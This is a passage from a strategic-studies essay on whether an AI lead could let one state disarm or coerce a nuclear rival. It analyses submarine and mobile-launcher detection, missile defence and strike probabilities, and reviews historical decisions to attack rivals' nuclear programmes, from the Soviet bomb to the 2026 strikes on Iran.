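Decisive superiority might not require a rebuilt army. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to the US Senate that draws on Mitre's paper with Joel Predd, describes a possible "wonder weapon", a first cyber strike so effective that the victim could not strike back in kind. Mitre asks what Washington would do if a laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. Aschenbrenner likewise suggests that the first superintelligences might be enough on their own, through hacking and a limited number of drones. This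 is the most plausible way for a lead of months to matter, since it avoids most of the slow stages. It is also the hardest to test in advance, because nobody can rehearse an attack on an entire foreign military.

Mitre also observes that adopting a technology has usually mattered more than inventing it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that to adopt an innovation, a military needs the money to buy it and the ability to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but by 1941 the Japanese and American navies used them better. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine and suggests that its military uses could spread quickly because private companies drive much of its development.

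Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe make a related argument in *Engines of Power*, which uses electricity as its main case. General-purpose technologies affect many parts of a military, but only after a long delay, and partly by making the wider economy more productive. Militaries gain most when their country has a strong industry in that technology. For AI, that industry includes chips and data centres, where the United States is far ahead. The theory therefore predicts that power will shift slowly, but the shift might still favour the United States.

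History may be a poor guide if AI can do much of the adapting itself. Armies took decades to reorganise around earlier inventions partly because people had to work out new methods and teach them to one another. An AI could run the war games, write the manuals and train each soldier individually. It would have more trouble with resistance from officers who stood to lose their jobs, although countries at war tend to overcome this.

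Imitation is a more immediate problem for the leader. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that rivals can now reproduce an AI breakthrough within months or even weeks, because researchers publish, move between countries and release open models. Aschenbrenner fears a worse outcome, in which Chinese spies steal a finished model and China uses it to start its own intelligence explosion. The American lead might then shrink to the time it took to copy the files, though China would still have fewer chips to run the model on.

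Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve itself. A lead of months is decisive only if the leader's AI improves too quickly for rivals to keep up by copying, and if the leader can either get that progress through testing and production or win with software alone. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a decisive advantage would need an extremely rapid or sudden leap, since gradual progress would let rivals keep pace. People who expect no such advantage have to assume that self-improvement stays fairly slow, or that the follower always gets a comparable model before the leader can use its own. METR found that one company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. That is well short of a 27-fold acceleration, and it concerns software rather than weapons, but it shows that acceleration has begun, and nobody knows how far it will go.

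Karl Mueller warns in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that leaders may act on their fears before anyone settles this argument. A government that fears new drones can watch its rival build the factories and still have years to copy the weapons or find a defence. Preparations for a cyber attack are much harder to see, so a leader who fears one has more reason to act early and on weaker evidence.

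## Whether an AI lead could disarm a nuclear-armed rival

A country with much better AI might win every conventional battle and still not dare to invade a rival that kept its second-strike capability, since even a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities. To remove that capability, the leading country would have to find, block or shoot down nearly every nuclear weapon the rival has.

### Why a weak nuclear state is hard to conquer

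Before nuclear weapons, an army usually had to defeat enemy forces before it could devastate the enemy's population. Nuclear missiles removed that step. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that this change mattered more than the size of the explosions. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny. Before 1945, such a state would have needed a powerful ally to hold off a determined great power. Today its own nuclear weapons are enough to deter an invasion, even though the United States has thousands more.

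Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker state can win if it cares more, and Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about ending his family's rule. A country whose economy grew tenfold because of AI would gain little ability to seize a nuclear rival's territory.

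### What each side has

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads. The breakdown below comes from its table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*. The American stockpile figure comes from the same team's *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, and the American breakdown from Kristensen and colleagues' 2024 count.

| | China | United States |
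|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | About 620 | About 3,700 |
| Warheads deployed with forces | Perhaps 34 | About 1,770 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 343 silos and 132 trucks, 409 warheads | Silos only, 400 warheads |
| Missile submarines | 6, with 72 warheads | 14, with about 970 warheads |
| Bombers | 20 warheads | About 300 warheads |
| Shorter-range weapons | About 100 warheads on missiles | About 100 bombs in Europe |

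The Chinese breakdown includes warheads in storage, where China keeps most of them, while the American one includes only deployed warheads. Many Chinese silos may also be empty. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 of the 320 new silos in China's northern deserts hold missiles, but Kristensen and colleagues have seen no widespread loading in satellite images.

### The case that a large lead endangers deterrence

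States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and building many of them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that accurate missiles and better sensors are defeating the first two methods. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. Firing two warheads at a silo would raise the chance to 99%, if their failures were unrelated. Targeting China's 343 silos this way would take 686 warheads, and American submarines alone carry more than that.

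A silo therefore offers little protection unless its owner can launch before the warheads land. Weapons that move are harder for an attacker to destroy. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker has to do at once: prevent the rival from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, its mobile launchers and its silos, intercept any missiles it still fires, and overcome the attacker's own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks cost has been the main obstacle, and that AI could remove it by the mid-2030s.

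The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out a dollar of the other side's weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, defence is unaffordable. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, the attacker can no longer afford to overwhelm the defence by building more missiles.

But that example needs a hundredfold fall in cost, while the article predicts a roughly tenfold fall, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious. At the two space-launch companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration make up roughly 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from parts and factory work. Pimpale expects parts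 to become much cheaper because, for example, a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. An earlier and longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, mentions savings of "orders of magnitude", which is closer to what the argument requires.

### Finding submarines

A moving submarine can leave a faint wake on the surface, which satellite radar can detect in some conditions. Pimpale proposes a large constellation of radar satellites, backed by others whose lasers could detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow whatever the satellites found. AI would combine the data and steer the drones.

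Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote on the subject for *Foreign Affairs*, argued against this in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Seawater blocks almost all radar, the oceans are getting noisier, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. Most underwater drones cannot stay out for long. A defender can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. China can also keep its submarines near its own coast, where it could sabotage foreign sensors. Fearon relays a suggestion that China put its submarines in Lake Qinghai.

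The history of submarine tracking is less reassuring for the defender. Lieber and Press point out that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Soviet submarines were louder than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. China has only six missile submarines, all based on Hainan island, and usually only some of them are at sea. American submarines are harder to find, since they can sail straight into two oceans. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical reason to doubt the survival of the American submarine force, but this has little bearing on whether China's would survive.

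### Finding mobile launchers

AI should be well suited to finding China's 132 truck-mounted launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and software could search all of them for the size, weight and movements of a missile truck. In peacetime, the trucks also sit in garrisons whose locations are known. Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, and an attack on an alert opponent much harder.

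Once the trucks have dispersed, the defender has many cheap ways to make them hard to find. Crews can move at night, hide in tunnels or under netting, and set out decoys. They can also choose their routes by private coin flips, whose results, as Fearon stresses, no AI could predict. A satellite could still follow a truck once it moved, but the area to search would grow quickly during any gap in coverage. In open country, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 300 square kilometres after ten minutes, and within about 2,800 after thirty. Doubling the speed would quadruple both areas.

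The attacker could respond with more satellites and with AI that learns to recognise decoys. Pimpale expects the country with better AI to win this contest because it could improve its methods faster, and estimates that once its AI lead was sufficient, it would need two to five years to develop a working first strike. But AI can also help the defender hide. An essay from the Modern War Institute describes underwater drones that imitate a submarine's signature and fake images that an intruder inserts into a satellite feed.

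Edward Geist of RAND goes further. According to Fearon, Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that combining so many incomplete sensor readings into one reliable picture may be a problem no computer can solve quickly enough to be useful. Geist and Alvin Moon have since described other such limits, which follow from physics and the theory of computation. Winter-Levy is less sure that the problem is unsolvable. Results about computational difficulty often concern exact answers in the worst case, and a good approximation is enough for most purposes. A disarming strike is an exception, because if the approximation misses 1% of the targets, the surviving weapons could still destroy several of the attacker's cities.

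### Disabling command and control

A missile crew needs an order to fire, so an attacker could try to block that order. Winter-Levy considers cyber attacks the most plausible way AI might weaken command and control.

Defenders can cut their nuclear systems off from outside networks and use printed code tables, as Fearon recommends. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, too deep for a direct hit to destroy. Killing the leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister can order retaliation if an attack destroys the country. Russia is thought to have kept Perimeter, a Soviet system that passes on the authority to launch when contact with the leadership is lost.

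The attacker may need only a short delay, however. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine can travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, while Pimpale assumes that leaders need more than fifteen to assess a warning and order a launch. A cyber attack that confused the warning system could delay that order further. But it would leave the weapons intact, so the attacker would still have to destroy them before the system recovered. The attacker also could not rehearse on the real network, because a defender who noticed the intrusion could mistake it for the start of a war.

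Fearon concedes that a country would have no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail its leaders, and adds that nuclear weapons might not then be among the country's five worst problems.

### Shooting down what is left

Missile defence would only have to stop the missiles that survived the first strike, and Pimpale considers it what makes the plan viable. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting. It would have to fire six at each warhead to be 99% sure of stopping it, so all 44 could stop about seven warheads. Pimpale imagines around 100,000 cheap interceptors in orbit instead.

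Even that number may be too small. Satellites circle the Earth, so only a few interceptors would be over the right place when missiles launched. A forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. If the requirement grows in proportion, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from the same area. By comparison, China has built 320 silos in three fields. Attackers can also add decoys, which usually cost less than interceptors, or use hypersonic missiles that change course.

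A state can also deliver a nuclear weapon without a missile. Fearon suggests smuggling small bombs into a rival's cities along drug-trafficking routes, or releasing underwater drones near its ports. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. An AI that watched every border and port might catch such attempts, but Fearon doubts anyone could count on catching them all. Smuggling is a desperate measure, though, because it could start a war if someone found a bomb.

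### How certain an attacker could be

Suppose an attacker faces 300 nuclear weapons and has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, three weapons survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. For a 95% chance of destroying them all, the attacker's chance of missing each weapon could be no higher than about one in 6,000.

Interceptors that stopped nine out of ten surviving weapons would raise the chance that nothing got through from 5% to 74%. That supports Pimpale's view of missile defence, but about a one-in-four chance of losing at least one city would remain.

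Independence is a strong assumption, because many weapons may survive or perish for the same reason. The result changes enormously with the way failures are connected:

| How the failures are connected | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| Each weapon's fate is independent | 3 | 5% |
| Weapons sit in 25 groups of 12, and each group shares one fate | 3 | 78% |
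| All 300 share one fate | 3 | 99% |
| The attacker has 297 perfect shots for 300 targets | 3 | 0% |
| As in the first row, with a 10% risk of a flaw that lets a tenth of the weapons survive | 5.7 | 4% |

In the first four rows, the attacker destroys 99% of the weapons on average. Grouping missiles on submarines helps the attacker, since finding a submarine means finding all twelve of its missiles. But it also makes the rare failures much worse for the attacker, because a submarine that escapes still has all twelve. A defender does better with several kinds of weapons, because a method that finds one kind does not find the rest.

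The flaw in the last row might be a decoy that fools every sensor or a spy who gives the defender an hour's warning. It matters more as the attacker gets better. An attacker who almost never missed would have a nearly 100% chance of success without the flaw, but at most about 90% with it.

Nobody can measure the risk of such a flaw. Fearon argues that a disarming strike is a one-off operation with thousands of steps, which no one can test under real conditions. An air traffic system is also complicated, but it runs every day, so engineers can correct its mistakes. AI might build a better simulation of the strike, but no one could tell whether it was better or just more convincing. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply trust an AI system's conclusion that it had located every Chinese weapon.

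Some strategists think it is worth being able to destroy most of a rival's weapons, even if not all of them, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy says that this approach, known as damage limitation, has long been American policy, while most academics think that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would do unacceptable harm. Leaders would have to decide for themselves how much damage they could accept, and a leader who expected to lose everything anyway might accept a lot.

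The sceptics have the better argument as long as the defender has time to respond. Many countermeasures are crude, so a country can use them without the best AI. The sceptics' argument is weaker if AI improves very fast. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that there could be dangerous periods if one country turned AI progress into military advantage faster than its rival could adapt. Netting and decoys take weeks or months, but silo fields can take years. China began building its fields in 2020 and was still working on them in 2026.

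### Dictating terms without disarming

A state that cannot disarm its rival can still put pressure on it, though past attempts are discouraging. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength but little influence over anything the regime considers vital. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin during that period.

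Pressure works better on issues that matter less to the target. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's existence. They conclude that if deterrence holds, a United States that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world. It might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, for example.

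The leading state might get further by patiently making many small demands. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a state that builds up overwhelming conventional forces, weakens its rival's industry with attacks it can deny, and asks for one concession at a time. No single demand would justify a nuclear war, but nobody knows in advance which demand might provoke one. A ruler may put up with years of pressure and then react violently to a minor insult.

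Partial disarmament would make such pressure more effective. A government that expected only three of its missiles to survive an attack, rather than 300, would bid less confidently in Fearon's auction and find the attacker's threats easier to believe. Coercion therefore seems a more realistic use of an AI lead than a disarming strike, but it would work slowly and give the rival time to rebuild its deterrent.

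### Why China has more to fear

To disarm China, the United States would have to neutralize six missile submarines, 132 missile trucks and a few hundred silos. To disarm the United States, China would have to find 14 submarines, each carrying on average about 70 warheads, roughly as many as China's entire submarine force carries. It would also need 800 warheads, more than it owns, to aim two at each of America's 400 land-based missiles. The United States also currently leads in AI. Chinese leaders therefore have more reason to fear being disarmed than American leaders do.

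Having better reasons to attack does not make the attack likely to succeed. Kristensen and colleagues think no attack could stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because it can disperse launchers among tunnels across vast mountain ranges. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also concludes that the United States could "probably not" overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its defences. The post expresses more concern about Russia, which has a far larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI.

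### What fear alone could do

Governments can respond to the fear of a disarming strike long before anyone could carry one out, most simply by building more weapons. Kristensen and colleagues list the wish to protect its forces from a first strike and to overcome missile defences among several causes of China's nuclear expansion. According to Semafor, the nuclear expert Tong Zhao thinks the main cause was a belief that China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, as Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces*.

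Lieber and Press argue that disarmament treaties could now increase the danger, since each weapon a country gives up is one fewer for an attacker to find. A larger arsenal might make Chinese leaders calmer in a crisis. But if American planners respond by buying more interceptors and satellites, both countries will have spent a great deal without becoming safer.

Governments can also prepare to fire sooner. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards what Chinese texts call an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would launch its missiles before incoming warheads landed. In a 2021 exercise, a Chinese missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The standard procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered the troops to launch on the spot. Kristensen and colleagues caution that such drills don't prove a change of policy, and that the United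 States and Russia have long been able to launch on warning too.

A country that launches quickly risks firing on a false alarm. If the chance of such a mistake were 1% a year, it would be 18% over twenty years. Leaders who feared assassination or a cyber attack might go further and let junior commanders decide, or build a system that fires unless it keeps receiving a signal not to. Goldstein and Salib warn that such measures would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

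A lagging state might instead attack its rival's AI programme before the gap grew too large. It might even attack because it wrongly believed its rival had made a breakthrough. It could make this mistake because, as Winter-Levy points out, a country could use better AI to analyse data it already collected without its rival knowing.

Uncertainty could also restrain an attacker, who would know even less about what might go wrong. Uncertainty is most dangerous during a crisis, when each side may fear that the other is about to strike. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but Chinese officials have said privately that it might do so if someone attacked its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. The Pentagon thinks China might also respond this way to a non-nuclear attack that threatened its command system. American hackers who entered that system only to spy on it would look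 much like hackers preparing to disable it, and Chinese leaders might have only minutes to tell the difference.

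## When leaders have attacked a rival's weapons programme

Several governments have had to decide whether to attack a rival before it built its first nuclear weapon. They expected the balance of power to shift against them, and they had to guess how the rival would behave once it had the bomb. A government losing an AI race would face a similar choice.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as seriously considered if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised it, asked another country to help with it, or argued for it in private. A state was more likely to attack or seriously consider it if the two states had fought each other before, if the state with the nuclear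 programme was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. The estimated effect of past fighting is almost three times its standard error. Fox and colleagues got the same figure in 2020 when they reran the analysis with Fuhrmann and Kreps' data and code, which rules out a calculation error but doesn't test the method.

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2007. Most took place during wars already under way. For example, Allied commandos, bombers and saboteurs attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway from 1942 to 1944, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. The survey also describes about ten pairs of countries in which one considered attacking the other but did not.

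Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred states from attacking. This is surprising, because leaders who decided against an attack often gave those reasons. Indira Gandhi, for example, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, and Fuhrmann reports that Indian officials feared condemnation. The finding may be due to the dataset, which counts attacks that leaders considered and rejected alongside those they carried out. The dataset may therefore be better at showing which states consider attacking than which ones go through with it.

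### The Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

In early 1946, only the United States had nuclear weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project to build them, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy the means to make them. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested in a speech that the United States start a war for the sake of peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech. Soon afterwards, the Air Force suspended a general who had told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet atomic bomb sites in a week.

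An attack would probably not have worked. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. A committee of American officers estimated in 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

American leaders also thought they had more time. The CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb when the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. After that, preventive war would have meant attacking a nuclear power, though one with very few bombs. NSC-68, a review of American strategy from April 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly because it was unlikely to win the war quickly and many Americans would find it repugnant. Eisenhower mused about preventive war in the 1953 letter to Dulles,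 but his administration's official policy rejected it by the end of 1954.

### The Chinese bomb, 1963 and 1964

Fourteen years after the first Soviet nuclear test, the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. President Kennedy wanted options for attacking China, which would have been much safer than attacking the Soviet Union. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents. In January 1963 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so much that it would be "intolerable".

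In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, sent back a list of ways to force China to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. The list included sabotage, a naval blockade, air strikes, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, and a single tactical nuclear weapon. Even General Curtis LeMay, a hawk, advised that using force openly was unrealistic. China might sign under pressure and later break the treaty, and an attack without Soviet support could escalate.

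Kennedy therefore tried to get Soviet support. In July the American envoy Averell Harriman raised the subject in Moscow, with instructions to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba by American-backed exiles.

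The Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional air strikes in December, a month after Kennedy's death. The plan needed so many flights that the Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese nuclear bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia for the foreseeable future. American weapons could reach China, but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States, so China would have strong reason to be careful. The danger was political, because China's neighbours might lean towards Beijing and away from Washington. The threat to the United States was therefore closer to a loss of primacy than to disarmament.

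In April 1964 Johnson completed a study of possible attacks on China's nuclear facilities. He thought destroying them might discourage India and Japan from building their own bombs. But American intelligence might have missed some sites, and a successful attack would delay China by perhaps four or five years, after which it would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson concluded that the threat from a Chinese bomb didn't justify these risks.

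President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers met on 15 September 1964 and preferred to let China test its first atomic bomb rather than attack its nuclear sites without provocation. Johnson agreed the same day. He was about to fight an election as the peace candidate and wanted no war with China. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, approached the Soviet ambassador once more about joint action, without success, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

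Much of the intelligence behind the debate was wrong. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, and in August they predicted that China would not test before the end of the year. The bomb used enriched uranium, which the plant at Lanzhou had been making since January. Robert Johnson had thought China might never complete that plant. Even a fully successful commando raid on Baotou might have left the supply for the first bomb untouched.

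George Rathjens, an arms control official, did not accept that the danger was small. He argued after the test that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States much more than it would hurt China. But a committee that reviewed the options did not recommend an attack. Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good, since China did not use its new weapons to attack its neighbours. They also think nobody can know what Kennedy would have done. Bundy later dismissed the episode as talk, but the Joint Chiefs' plans and the approach to Moscow suggest it was more than that.

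### The Soviet threat to China, 1969

In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. That August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. Fuhrmann believes that the Soviet Union seriously considered such an attack, while Burr and Richelson leave open whether it was only threatening one.

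China already had a few nuclear weapons, though none could reach Washington. If a Soviet attack had left even one intact, China might have used it to destroy a city in the Soviet Far East, and a conventional war along such a long border could have lasted years. The Nixon administration also signalled that it would not welcome an attack. The Soviet and Chinese prime ministers met at Beijing airport in September, and border talks began in October. If Moscow mainly wanted to frighten China into negotiating, it succeeded without attacking.

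### The attacks that went ahead

Leaders have been readier to attack countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

| Attack | Stated aim | Was regime change an aim? | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | Stop Iraq from using the Osirak reactor to make bombs | No | Reactor destroyed, but Iraq continued in secret | 11 people killed at the site |
| Israel on Syria, 2007 | None at the time, as Israel stayed silent until 2018 | No | Reactor destroyed | No military retaliation |
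| United States and allies on Iraq, 2003 | Remove weapons of mass destruction and Saddam Hussein | Yes | Government overthrown; no active nuclear weapons programme found | About 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians killed |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Cripple the nuclear programme and, for Israel, the missile programme | Not officially | Enrichment sites badly damaged; inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium | About 30 people killed in Israel and over 1,000 in Iran |
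| The United States and Israel on Iran, 2026 | Destroy missiles and the navy, and prevent a nuclear weapon | Yes, though Washington was inconsistent about it | Supreme leader killed, but the system of government outlasted him | Thousands killed; severe disruption to oil supplies |

Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, justified the 1981 attack on Iraq's nuclear reactor as a matter of national survival, saying that Iraqi bombs would have meant another Holocaust. A single raid was enough because Iraq had only one essential reactor. It is less clear whether the raid made Israel safer, because Saddam Hussein responded by expanding a secret enrichment programme. During the Gulf War ten years later, American bombers did not attack some of Iraq's nuclear sites because American officials did not know they existed.

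The Syrian case shows how much a leader's decision to attack depends on the threat to their own country. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor at al Kibar, which Syria was building with North Korean help. Fuhrmann quotes Bush's memoir, which describes the mission as militarily straightforward but likely to cause "severe blowback". Bush refused, and Israel bombed the reactor itself. A Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel much more than the United States. Israel's silence about the strike made it easier for Syria's ruler, Bashar al-Assad, not to respond. Syria bulldozed the remains, and few governments complained.

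In 2003 the United States launched a full invasion of Iraq, which the Bush administration presented as a way to stop the spread of dangerous weapons, as Horschig writes in *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*. Regime change had been official American policy since 1998, so the weapons were never the only motive. Investigators later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. Saddam could not or would not prove that the weapons were gone, which is partly why the United States fought a preventive war over a shift in power that was not coming.

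Horschig, writing before June 2025, thought further airstrikes like those of 1981 and 2007 were unlikely. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces, senior commanders and scientists. American bombers joined in on 22 June, mainly to hit the enrichment plant that Iran had built inside a mountain at Fordow. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the operation was not about regime change, although President Trump raised the possibility online the same day. A ceasefire followed two days later. Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme, but an early American intelligence assessment was that they had delayed it by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Nobody outside Iran knew for certain where about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium had gone.

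Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, this time with much larger aims. They killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Trump told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing was over. Instead, Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states and stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a form of retaliation Fuhrmann had warned about more than a decade earlier. The ceasefire in April left the enriched uranium to later negotiations.

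Limited strikes on Iran bought time, but they left a hostile government with the knowledge and perhaps the material to try again. Removing that government can then look like the only lasting solution, but a government has far more reason to fight back against an attempt to remove it than against a limited strike. A strike on a rival's AI programme could escalate in the same way.

### Cuba, 1962

None of these attackers risked immediate nuclear retaliation from the target. Kennedy accepted that risk in October 1962, after a spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He ordered a naval blockade and prepared an invasion. He later told an aide that he had thought the chance of war was between one in three and one in two.

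The military case for taking that risk was that the missiles would change the nuclear balance. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, and the 40 launchers it planned for Cuba would have roughly doubled that number. Missiles in Cuba would also have cut the warning time for much of the United States. The Joint Chiefs thought this mattered a great deal and recommended air strikes.

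Defense Secretary Robert McNamara disagreed. The United States had thousands of warheads that could reach the Soviet Union, while the Soviets had only a few hundred that could reach the United States. Forty more launchers would not have let the Soviets disarm the United States, and they could already destroy some American cities. McNamara told colleagues on the first day of the crisis that the problem was mainly domestic politics. Kennedy had publicly warned in September that he would not tolerate offensive missiles in Cuba, and congressional elections were weeks away. Allies might also have doubted his promises elsewhere, above all in Berlin.

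Kennedy combined the two explanations in a television interview that December. He said the missiles would have changed the balance of power politically, or would have appeared to, and that "appearances contribute to reality".

McNamara's view fits the numbers better. If he was right, Kennedy ran a serious risk of nuclear war over credibility and political standing, which are closer to primacy than to survival. That is an uncomfortable precedent for AI, because it suggests that leaders might take extreme risks over a rival's lead even if it didn't threaten their nuclear forces. But Kennedy also tried to avoid war. He rejected the air strikes, gave Khrushchev time to back down, and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement.

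The photographs also mattered because they showed Kennedy what the Soviet Union was building in Cuba, roughly when it would be ready, and what Moscow would have to remove. A photograph of a data centre could not show how capable the AI inside it was.

### How far the pattern reaches

The states that carried out peacetime strikes attacked countries that had no nuclear weapons. Most struck from the air and sent no army, though the 2003 invasion of Iraq was the major exception. The attackers also had a long history of hostility with their targets. Israel had fought wars against Iraq and Syria before it struck them, but it did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants. Fuhrmann suggests this was partly because Israel and Algeria had never fought a major war.

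Sobek, Foster and Robison find that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to a nuclear weapon and falls sharply once it has one, which supports the importance of nuclear retaliation as a deterrent. If leaders thought about superintelligence in the same way, the most dangerous period would be just before a rival got it. But the United States and China have both had nuclear weapons for decades, so each already has the protection that Iraq, Syria and Iran lacked.

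The conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps identify make an American attack on China look more likely than a Chinese attack on the United States. The two countries fought each other in Korea and have very different interests, but only China is an autocracy. The comparison is only suggestive, because the dataset leaves out targets that already had nuclear weapons, and leaders may have reasoned differently in those cases.

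A weapons programme is also harder to destroy when it has more targets. Israel had to destroy only one reactor in Iraq and one in Syria. Iran had several important sites, which made the task much harder. China and the United States have many data centres, and a developer can keep copies of a model in more than one of them. An attacker might still find a bottleneck, such as the power supply to the largest training site, but it would have to be one the rival could not replace quickly.

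Covert attacks look more feasible. Horschig counts 70 operations against nuclear programmes between 1940 and 2023, including sabotage, cyber attacks and assassinations. Israel is the suspect in many of them. Some of the operations targeted countries with nuclear weapons. The United States has reportedly interfered with North Korean missile tests, and a Russian hacking group targeted three American nuclear laboratories in 2022, though nobody knows whether it wanted to disrupt their work or only to spy. The states responsible for covert operations have seldom suffered serious consequences. This record gives some support to the lower steps of MAIM, such as spying and quiet sabotage, but little to bombing a nuclear power's data centres.

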